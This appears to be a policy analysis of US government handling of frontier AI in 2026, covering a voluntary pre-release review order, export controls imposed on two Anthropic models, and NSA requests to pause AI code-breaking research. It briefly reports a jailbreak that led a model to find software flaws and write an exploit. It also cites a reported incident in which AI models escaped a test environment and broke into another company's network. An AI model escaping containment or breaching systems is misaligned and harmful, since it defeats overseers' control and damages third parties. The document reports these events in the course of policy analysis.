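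The example also assumes that officials would want to classify a decisive weapon. But they might fear that secrecy would slow American companies and let China build the weapon first. Officials can also classify scientific or economic matters that are not weapons. So knowing exactly what officials thought AI was would not fully explain what they chose to keep secret.

### Officials disagree with each other

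US government agencies may not share a single belief about AI. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes "fiercely divided Cabinet factions" that the Super Intelligence Force must reconcile. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Wiles have quietly encouraged some oversight, including the Commerce Department's voluntary reviews of new models. Sacks and Michael worry that new rules could slow AI companies down or reduce competition.

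Their positions on oversight do not show who thinks AI is a weapon. Michael, a senior official in the department that would use AI in a war, sides with those who are wary of regulation. He could do so because he thinks AI is just another industry, or because he thinks it will decide the next war and America must build it as quickly as possible. Bessent could support model reviews because he worries about hackers attacking banks, without thinking of AI as a weapon.

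Kupor told Curi that there was "no daylight" between Trump and anyone else on the need to win. Officials can agree on that and still disagree about what they are trying to win, such as a market or a military advantage.

Agencies also see different parts of AI. The NSA sees models that might break codes, the Commerce Department sees products that American companies want to export, the Energy Department sees tools for its scientists, and the Justice Department sees possible crimes. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports that the department set up its own task force in November 2026 to coordinate its AI enforcement. An NSA analyst could reasonably call a code-breaking model a weapon while a Commerce official called a customer service model a product, even though the two models might share most of their weights.

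Disagreement makes inaction more likely, because a new policy usually needs support from several offices. Suppose, again with invented figures, that five officials must all agree before the White House asks Congress for an AI secrecy law. If each has an 80% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, all five will agree only about a third of the time. The White House would then usually not ask for the law, even though each official was likely to favour it.

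Officials and policies also change. By October 2026, Sacks was no longer the White House's AI chief, although he had joined the task force. Trump replaced Biden's memorandum less than two years after Biden issued it. So knowing what officials believed in 2024 may not help outsiders much to explain why their successors left AI research unclassified in 2026.

### Acts that would reveal more

Broad classification would be much stronger evidence that officials see AI as a decisive weapon than its absence is that they don't. In the invented example with strong barriers, 30 of the 100 governments that see a decisive weapon classify AI research, and so do 2 of the other 100. An outsider who saw a government classify it should therefore raise the estimated chance that the government sees a decisive weapon from 50% to about 94%. A narrow decision would be weaker evidence, because officials who only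 wanted to control a few specific dangers might also classify a method for breaking one cipher.

Some other acts would indicate what a President believes about AI, because the law does not prevent them. A President who thought AI was a decisive weapon could ask Congress for a born-secret law, even if it would probably refuse. He could also publicly urge companies not to release downloadable models, but the Action Plan encouraged such releases. He could make it harder for foreign researchers to get visas for AI work, but Biden ordered the opposite.

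A government programme to build frontier models would also be evidence of how officials see AI, because it would be expensive and duplicate what companies already sell. Trump's June 2026 memorandum lets security agencies develop their own AI, but only as an exception, when a commercial product would not be suitable.

The clearest sign that officials see AI as a weapon might be a rule that reserved the best models for government use. Such a rule would mean losing sales, tax revenue and industry support, which officials would be unlikely to give up over an ordinary product. The Commerce Department's export order of June 2026 restricted two Anthropic models but did not reserve them for the government.

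The Super Intelligence Force's recommendations could provide better evidence in February 2027, if Trump publishes them. A proposal for security clearances across the leading laboratories would suggest its members had come to see AI as a weapon. Kupor has suggested a milder outcome, with different agencies each regulating part of AI. That would fit the belief that AI is a general technology with some dangerous uses.

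## Has the government deferred to the companies?

The Trump administration let AI companies shape its main policy on frontier models, but it has also delayed or stopped some of their releases. Officials deferred to the companies more when they set up a review process in the summer of 2026 than they have since.

### What the June order says

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals mostly with defending computers against hackers. It gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening federal networks and required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies could volunteer to help find and fix software flaws.

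Section 3, on frontier models, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the President's science adviser. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may not learn exactly why its model passed.

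A company does not have to do anything if its model passes the threshold. A developer may ask the government whether a model qualifies. It may then give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and may help officials choose those partners. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, although news reports often describe them as coming before the public release. A company that planned to give a model to banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 November could give officials access from the start of September.

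Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what officials can do under Section 3. Section 5 preserves every power that agencies have under other laws, and says that the order gives nobody a right to enforce in court. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its separate export powers against two Anthropic models.

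The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the AI testing centre CAISI, already had voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that these gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not require anyone to publish the test results, and some frontier developers had not signed one. The Commerce Department announced further agreements with leading laboratories earlier in 2026.

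The Congressional Research Service warns that the new process could miss important risks if large developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if officials have too little time. The order also provides no new money. Officials may ask participating companies detailed questions about how they designed their models and what data they used. The government would then store the answers in systems that hackers would want to break into.

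### The draft that Trump dropped

The order was scaled back from a more ambitious idea. In early May, after Anthropic revealed the hacking ability of its Mythos model, the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting all new models, according to a New York Times report described in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Even then, some officials wanted the government to see models first without being able to block them.

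Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some company executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that the order could get in the way of America's lead over China.

The draft soon leaked. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* prints the full text, which is almost the same as the order Trump signed in June. In both versions, the review is voluntary, the NSA's director can designate models, and the same sentence disclaims mandatory licensing. The draft Trump rejected was stronger mainly because it asked companies for voluntary access up to 90 days before release to partners, 60 days earlier than the signed order.

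Three men reportedly objected to Trump's AI executive order: David Sacks, who had left his post as the White House's AI chief in March but still advised Trump; Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI; and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that all three spoke to Trump on the evening before the planned signing or that morning. Semafor reports that they persuaded the White House to call off the signing, with help from sympathetic staff at the National Economic Council and in the Vice President's office. Musk publicly disputed having pressed for the cancellation, according to the business news site PYMNTS.

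Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that reviews would slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary system might later become compulsory. Another source gave Axios a simpler reason, that Trump "just hates regulation".

Not every company opposed the draft. OpenAI supported it, according to Semafor, and some companies wanted a review of about 14 days, according to KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster. More than 60 conservative figures, led by former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, had urged Trump to go further and make testing mandatory.

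The order came back within two weeks. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross with reviving it. Executives at several of the largest AI companies also told the White House that it could not put off an order forever because their models were becoming too powerful. Trump approved the new version once he felt enough of the industry would accept 30 days.

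Sacks got much of what he wanted. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) says he secured the shorter window and kept the process voluntary when others wanted it mandatory. It also says he and Ryan Baasch, an economic adviser, pushed for the sentence on licensing. That sentence was already in the May draft, so they must have either won it earlier or been defending it against people who wanted it removed.

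### An unpublished rulebook

Under the order, officials were to work out the details of the voluntary process with AI developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the resulting framework, which officials finished by the 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August the White House went through the final version with a larger group of companies, but did not let anyone scan or photograph it.

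The benchmark and the threshold are classified, but the framework is not, and the order does not require it to be kept secret. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The White House had still not published the framework in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and whether companies could still share those models with foreign governments.

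Outsiders know about the framework from people who attended the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. One source described the definition in September as the government telling companies "you know what I mean", according to another Axios report, *Scoop* (2026).

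During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, only some employees could use it, and detailed logs would record who did. These rules resemble those for classified information, but they are based on an agreement and end with the review. Officials from several parts of government would take part in the review, and no single agency would be in charge.

The White House plan for vetting AI models exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes an administration trying to limit security risks without imposing rules so heavy that the United States loses the AI race to China. Open models were less capable than the best closed ones, so there is less reason to worry about them. But a company can withdraw a closed model if officials find a problem,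 whereas nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

The secrecy also affects companies unequally. Those that commented on the draft framework had months to prepare, but a start-up that has not seen the framework cannot plan for it. Critics quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) warn that the government may be deciding which companies get a head start. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI in public.

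### Is the review a licence in disguise?

Adam Conner, who wrote the October article, made a broader argument in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He says the framework is "voluntary" in name only, because companies have seen what happens to a developer that officials are unhappy with. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank and frequent critic of Trump, published the piece.

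Conner's best evidence is the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 26 June, two weeks after the export order against Anthropic, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners. The company said the government had asked it to limit the release, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

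Accounts differ on how closely officials controlled the preview. OpenAI said it had told the government which partners were participating. The Chinese business reporter 高 (2026) writes in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* that officials had to approve access one customer at a time. Jessica Ji, a Georgetown University analyst quoted in the article, calls the arrangement "soft compliance". She thinks a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model is a national security risk.

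The argument is persuasive about the largest closed models. OpenAI waited for officials before a full launch, as a licence would have required. But a company that launches without a required licence knows it is breaking the law, while OpenAI faced only the possibility that officials would find some other power to use. OpenAI may also have agreed for its own reasons. It had supported the May draft, and good relations with the government were worth a 12-day delay.

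Frazier and Rozenshtein had reached almost the opposite view on 26 May, after the cancelled signing. They wrote that voluntary cooperation was the "ceiling" of this administration's policy on frontier AI, meaning officials would not go beyond it. The export order came 17 days later. But Frazier and Rozenshtein had also warned that without a settled process the government would make case-by-case demands through back channels, and the treatment of GPT-5.6 looks a lot like that.

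On 6 December, VandeHei reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and that the NSA sometimes slows models before release. He did not name the models, say how many there were, or give reasons for the decisions. He wrote that it was not entirely clear why officials kept this heavier regulation hidden.

His phrase "pulled back" could mean different things. It could describe the two Anthropic models in June, and perhaps the limited launch of GPT-5.6, all of which were already public knowledge. Or officials could have stopped models that the public has never heard of. If they did so over the companies' objections, the government has been much less deferential than its published order suggests. If a company instead asked for advice and decided for itself to hold a model back, his account would be consistent with deference.

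None of this is classification. Even if officials reject a model, the company can still, as far as anyone knows, let staff without security clearances study it, use it for research, and build the next model with the same methods.

### The secrecy companies supply themselves

Officials have less reason to classify frontier AI research because the companies already keep most of it secret. They became secretive gradually. Google published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and described its training data. In 2023, OpenAI left the model's size, data and training method out of its technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. The leading American companies also keep the weights of their best models on private servers.

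In April 2026, Anthropic declined to sell Claude Mythos Preview to the public and gave it only to selected organisations. It feared that hackers could use the model to attack critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026).

This gave the government most of what it could have wanted from classification, with few of its drawbacks. Anthropic chose to give up the sales, so nobody could demand compensation, and no judge had to consider a prior restraint. The chosen organisations could start using the model to look for flaws in their software without waiting for security clearances.

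But a company can also reverse its decision. By June, Anthropic was offering the public a newer model, Fable 5, though the export order then forced the company to take it down. A rival with a similarly capable model might never have held it back. Each company has to weigh the danger of releasing a model against the sales it would lose to competitors by withholding it, and a company that is short of money may give more weight to the sales.

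Company secrecy is also aimed mainly at competitors, and offers much weaker protection against a foreign intelligence agency.

The voluntary review does little to fill these gaps, because it begins only when a company plans a release. Axios reported that officials encouraged companies to share models as close as possible to public release, not early versions. If a laboratory trained a powerful model, never released it, and used it for a year to invent better training methods, the 30-day window would never begin. Those methods could be worth more to a foreign government than the models officials do examine.

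The companies keep secrets from the government too. Under a classification system, officials would at least know which discoveries they were protecting. Now they know only what companies choose to tell them and what intelligence agencies find out, and they cannot ask a company to guard a method they don't know about. The companies did tell the NSA about their progress in code-breaking, but no known rule required them to.

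### Deference and its rivals

There is plenty of evidence that officials like to let companies write the rules. The three leading laboratories edited the framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* describes a draft order, circulated inside the administration in 2026, that would have created a body through which the leading developers regulated themselves. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), a news report from October, says Zuckerberg proposed an AI accord at a state dinner for China's leader and then drafted it, though Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

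Officials have also been willing to hurt a leading company. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not let the military use its models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. An administration that believed companies should make such decisions would have accepted the refusal or bought from another supplier, without trying to punish Anthropic.

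That dispute suggests a different reason for restraint: the government needs the companies. In his June memorandum on national security, Trump told agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. Executive Order 14409 directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Officials therefore want to distribute for defence the same models that worry them most, and hospital staff without clearances could not use a classified model. The government's dependence on the companies explains this part of the policy well, but not why the Pentagon risked losing a supplier.

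Lack of expertise could also make officials cautious. Semafor argued in August that the private sector knows far more about AI safety than the government, and that the review mainly gives officials a head start on what is coming. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubt that CAISI has enough staff. They note that companies recently released six models in three months. A 90-day review could have left all six waiting at once, while a 30-day review would have left about two. An industry source also asked Axios why the Treasury should lead work on software flaws when other agencies had more experience.

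The NSA is the exception. VandeHei calls it the only agency with the skills and staff to test the best models for dangerous abilities. It reportedly slows some releases, and the administration asked companies to pause code-breaking research after their progress alarmed the agency. So officials have intervened most where they understand the subject best, as one would expect if a lack of expertise had held them back elsewhere. But hacking and code-breaking are also where models have shown the clearest dangers, so the pattern may have nothing to do with expertise.

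Lobbying is the best explanation for the cancelled signing. Trump heard from Sacks and two chief executives shortly before he dropped the order, and the later version was milder. But the companies disagreed with each other, and officials chose among them rather than simply obeying the industry. 高 reports that Anthropic wanted mandatory tests and a government power to block dangerous models, while Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia opposed early limits on open models. The exemption for open models suited those three companies, but Anthropic did not get its mandatory tests.

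All this lobbying was about reviews before release. Nobody has reported that a company lobbied against classification in 2026, or that officials proposed it. Lobbying can therefore explain why the review is weak, but it doesn't explain well why the government hasn't classified the research, since officials may never have brought the idea to Trump.

Trump himself gave fear of losing to China as his reason, and Sacks used it to argue against the draft. It probably mattered, since Trump repeated it whenever reporters asked. But it explains secrecy policy less well, because the same fear can support either side. Trump worried that rules would slow American companies, while intelligence officials worried that China would steal what those companies had found. Bessent wanted to discuss a similar review process with China, according to WIRED.

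These explanations overlap, and one official could believe all of them, but they lead to different expectations about what the government will do next.

| Main reason for restraint | What it would lead officials to do |
|---|---|
| Deference | Let a release go ahead when the company refuses a request they consider important |
| Dependence on the companies | Become stricter once agencies have their own models or several equally good suppliers |
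| Lack of expertise | Become stricter as agencies hire more testers, even if the models stay much the same |
| Lobbying | Change the rules after private contact with a company, in ways that help it against rivals |
| Fear of losing to China | Become stricter when Chinese models fall behind, and relax when they catch up |

Some of these tests would take years, and other events would make the results hard to interpret. If Chinese models fell further behind in 2027 while American models became better at hacking, stricter rules could be a response to either change.

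The companies' edits to the draft framework, if available, would show what each company asked for and what officials accepted. If officials took suggestions from all three laboratories even when these weakened the review, that would point to deference, whereas repeatedly favouring one company would look more like lobbying. Internal messages from May could show whether Trump had doubts about the order before Sacks called him.

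The most useful record would be a full account of one of the rejected models in VandeHei's report, including what the NSA found, what it asked for, whether the company objected, and what officials threatened to do if the company released the model anyway.

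## Why did the Commerce Department use export controls in June 2026?

Export controls let officials restrict an AI model immediately, without owning it, going to court or publishing a rule. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to block foreign nationals' access to two new Anthropic models, and it lifted the restrictions 18 days later. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein says in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

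### From release to reversal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was sold to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners, who used it to defend computer systems.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), Lutnick told the company that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain the danger.

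Americans could still lawfully use both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it switched the models off for everyone within hours. Allied governments lost access too. Anthropic had offered Mythos to the European Union only days earlier, after weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

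The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, that got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to less capable models. Several found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit.

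The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. David Sacks, the former White House AI chief, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the day of the order, that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak and that it thought the order was a misunderstanding.

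The Commerce Department may also have been responding to a report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. The report, which the government relations strategist Joseph Hoefer mentions in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026), relied on a single source, and Anthropic said officials had never raised the issue.

Hoefer points out that Anthropic's tests showing that older models can do the same things matter only if officials restrict a model because it gives adversaries something new. Officials could instead restrict any model with a dangerous ability. That approach is easier to administer, since they don't have to keep track of what every other model can do, but it could cover almost every frontier model. Lutnick did not say which approach he was using.

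On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos to a list of approved organisations. His letter, quoted in Reddie (2026), *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, also exempted the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Fable stayed offline. Lutnick reserved the right to change the restrictions again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

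The department dropped the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, although it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised officials earlier access to future models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

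On 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic and the same day Lutnick partly restored Mythos, OpenAI began a limited release of GPT-5.6. It did so at the government's request and is not known to have received an export-control letter. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) said this kind of arrangement should not become "the long-term default". In OpenAI's own tests, the strongest version found flaws in Chromium and Firefox but did not build a complete working attack on its own.

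### The legal basis

The Commerce Department's export rules cover technology with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the rules, usually publishes a list of the items that need a licence. But it can also privately notify one company, in an "is-informed letter", that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect immediately, with no public comment. The bureau had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

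Lutnick relied on a rule that allows these letters when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) accepts that Mythos's reported hacking ability gave him some factual basis for using the rule. But his order required a licence for every foreign national, including Canadians with no link to military intelligence. The law firm Mayer Brown says the government had never used the rule so broadly.

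He also cited a clause in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The clause is not limited to military intelligence, so it may support a broader ban. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked whether the department had first followed the act's process for consulting other agencies and notifying the public. In their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), they also asked whether other public models had the same abilities.

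Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place and that is-informed letters did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). He may be right about the letters, but the emerging-technology clause may still have required a review.

Lutnick needed the deemed-export rule to reach foreign nationals inside the United States. The rule covers only the release of technology or source code, which it treats as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. If an Indian engineer on a work visa copied Mythos's weights in San Francisco, the law could treat this as an export to India, but a permanent resident of the United States could copy them without a licence.

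The rule fits that engineer fairly well, because a person with the weights has the model itself. It fits Anthropic's customers much less well.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

A customer receives answers from the model but never sees its weights, design or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Anthropic therefore does not "release" the model's technology by providing answers. In 2016 the bureau explained that potential access to a technology is not by itself a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

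The bureau had taken a similar view of other online services. According to Mayer Brown, it concluded in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export if the provider did not transfer the underlying technology or source code. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Its supporters evidently thought the department needed new authority to do this, and the bill was still pending when Lutnick sent his letter.

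The government's best reply is that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training on its answers, a method called distillation that Anthropic had itself accused Chinese companies of using. If enough answers give a rival much of what the weights would, officials could argue that selling those answers releases the technology.

The Harvard essay compares a chatbot's answers to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answers should not count as a release just because they can be used for distillation. The argument is good for foreign users in the United States but weaker for users abroad, because sending controlled object code out of the country can still be an export.

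The risk of distillation also cannot easily justify a ban on everyone. Distillation takes a very large number of exchanges, far more than a lawyer in Toronto would need to have Fable summarise a contract. Limits on bulk use, or on customers with links to Chinese AI companies, would have been much easier to defend.

Rozenshtein suggests another argument the government could make. The export rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as certain hacking tools. If Fable explained how to build such a tool, the answer could be controlled technology, and Anthropic would clearly have released it to the user. According to an article in Just Security, frontier models can probably already generate information covered by export rules.

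But Lutnick restricted two whole models rather than just their dangerous answers. To justify that under Rozenshtein's theory, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop those answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

### The withdrawn rule on weights

The Biden administration had tried to control model weights through a published rule. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited exports of advanced chips and added the weights of some of the most powerful models to the control list. The rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, but exempted any whose developers had published the weights. Reddie explains that officials cannot practically contain a model once people around the world have downloaded it.

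The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation", but it had not formally done so when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. The Bureau of Industry and Security removed the rule from the regulations in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, and said that nobody had ever enforced it.

Enforcing the Biden administration's 2025 rule would not have taken Fable offline. The rule controlled only model weights, and Fable's weights stayed on Anthropic's servers while customers used the model over the internet. Lutnick's letter therefore went further than the rule, which his department had rejected as too burdensome, although the letter applied to only one company.

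The November rule also shows how officials can control remote access through an ordinary regulation. It requires licences for advanced chips in overseas data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Anyone can read and comment on the rule. Its summary does not mention any new control on access to AI models.

### A lawsuit and questions from Congress

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer and American legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion said that Fable was integral to its product and that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 export law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

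Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so no judge decided whether answering a prompt is an export. Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, confirmed the dismissal on 31 July in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Legion might have struggled even if Fable had stayed offline, because the 2018 law exempts export controls from the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies.

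Five Democratic senators sent the administration a letter with nine questions on 3 August (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026). They asked whether officials would again use export controls against foreign nationals inside the United States, how a company could challenge the evidence against its model, and what legal authority officials had for demanding changes to a model while threatening export controls.

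The senators were open to some government intervention, and pointed to a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network. But they worried that sudden, unexplained restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models. They wrote that the share price of one blacklisted Chinese laboratory had roughly doubled after Anthropic's shutdown.

They asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. No public reply was known as of early December. Kessler's testimony, given before their letter, remains the fullest public explanation of the order. He would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call".

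### How close was this to a security clearance?

Lutnick's order and a clearance system both restrict access partly by nationality. The table shows what the government allowed on each date, and what would probably happen if it classified Mythos. Anthropic offered less access than the government allowed, giving customers none for two weeks.

| Person | Under the 12 June letter | Mythos under the 26 June letter | If Mythos were classified |
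|---|---|---|---|
| American citizen | May use it | May use it | Only with a clearance and a need to know |
| Permanent resident of the United States | May use it | May use it | Generally barred |
| Foreign employee of Anthropic | Needs a licence | May use it | Generally barred |
| Foreign employee of an approved organisation | Needs a licence | May use it | Generally barred |
| Other foreign customer | Needs a licence | Needs a licence | Generally barred |

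The export controls most resembled classification inside Anthropic, where for two weeks foreign researchers could not lawfully use models they might have helped to build. Rozenshtein warned that the controls could exclude some of the people Anthropic needed to fix the jailbreak, and that a lasting rule would make it hard for American laboratories to recruit from abroad.

But nationality is weak evidence of whether a person is trustworthy. Officials investigate a person before granting a clearance, whereas Lutnick's order let any American use the models, including one who worked for a criminal gang. The order also excluded a British expert who was trying to protect hospitals from hackers.

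The order also did not make any information secret. An American who used Mythos to find a flaw could describe the flaw at a conference, and Anthropic could have published a paper on how it trained the model, both of which classification would have forbidden.

The order's main advantage for officials was speed. Lutnick needed only a letter to impose it and could withdraw it just as easily. Unlike classification, it did not require government ownership, and unlike a secrecy order, it did not require a patent application. In Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a critic of the shutdown called export controls "the fastest and least answerable instrument" available to the administration.

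### What the choice of tool suggests

Officials worried about what Fable's users could do with it. Classifying Anthropic's training methods would not have stopped a customer from using the jailbreak, so it would have been a poor remedy even if the law had clearly allowed it. The choice of export controls is therefore limited evidence about why the government has not classified frontier research.

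The export controls show that some officials took the military danger seriously. Lutnick cited a rule about foreign military intelligence, and Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Chatham House also notes reports that Anthropic engineers help the NSA use Mythos in hacking operations against adversaries. But Lutnick used the rules for civilian technology with military uses, not the State Department's rules for weapons, and he allowed Fable back on sale worldwide once it had a better filter. Both decisions fit the view of AI as a general technology with some dangerous uses much better than the view of it as a decisive weapon.

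The episode only partly supports the idea that the law prevents classification. Officials relied on a power that did not clearly cover Anthropic's customers, which suggests they had no better way to restrict a private model quickly. But they were worried enough to stretch that power, so legal doubts alone may not stop them from trying to impose secrecy, especially if they expect the company to comply before a judge can rule.

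Deference to private developers is the explanation that fits the order least well. Anthropic objected publicly and still had to withdraw its best models. If Sacks is right that the company had already refused a request, officials responded with coercion. They may have been unusually harsh because of Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and Rozenshtein cited reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities.

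Even so, the order probably made later requests harder for other companies to refuse. At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

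## Why has code-breaking research come closest to being classified?

In the autumn of 2026, the NSA asked the three leading American AI companies to pause their research on breaking codes. No public report describes a similar request about any other kind of AI research. The request was about which questions researchers could investigate, unlike the June export order and the reviews before release, which were about who could use a finished model.

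### From open publication to a pause

Anthropic was still publishing this kind of work in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two improved attacks that its researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents, and the other on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

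Some cryptographers welcomed the results. The internet was already moving to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist future quantum computers, and experts were still deciding which of them to trust. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought this "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", the study of how to break codes, unless AI undermined all the hard mathematical problems that ciphers depend on.

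By October, other experts were taking that possibility seriously. OpenAI had released more than 300 mathematical results from an internal model, which alarmed some of the world's leading cryptographers, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders*. Roberts (2026), in *A 'Mathpocalypse' is freaking out cyber and finance experts*, quoted a Johns Hopkins University expert as saying "We might lose public key cryptography". Public key cryptography lets a browser and a bank set up a private connection over an open network.

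The companies had more worrying results that they had not published. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

Anthropic's code-breaking research had been on hold since October, and Google's nearly stopped in November, according to a Reuters story carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). It is not clear when OpenAI stopped. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*, published on 30 November, reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had recently told staff not to use the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. Faisal (2026),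 in *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'*, adds that Chen wanted any such work kept "need-to-know".

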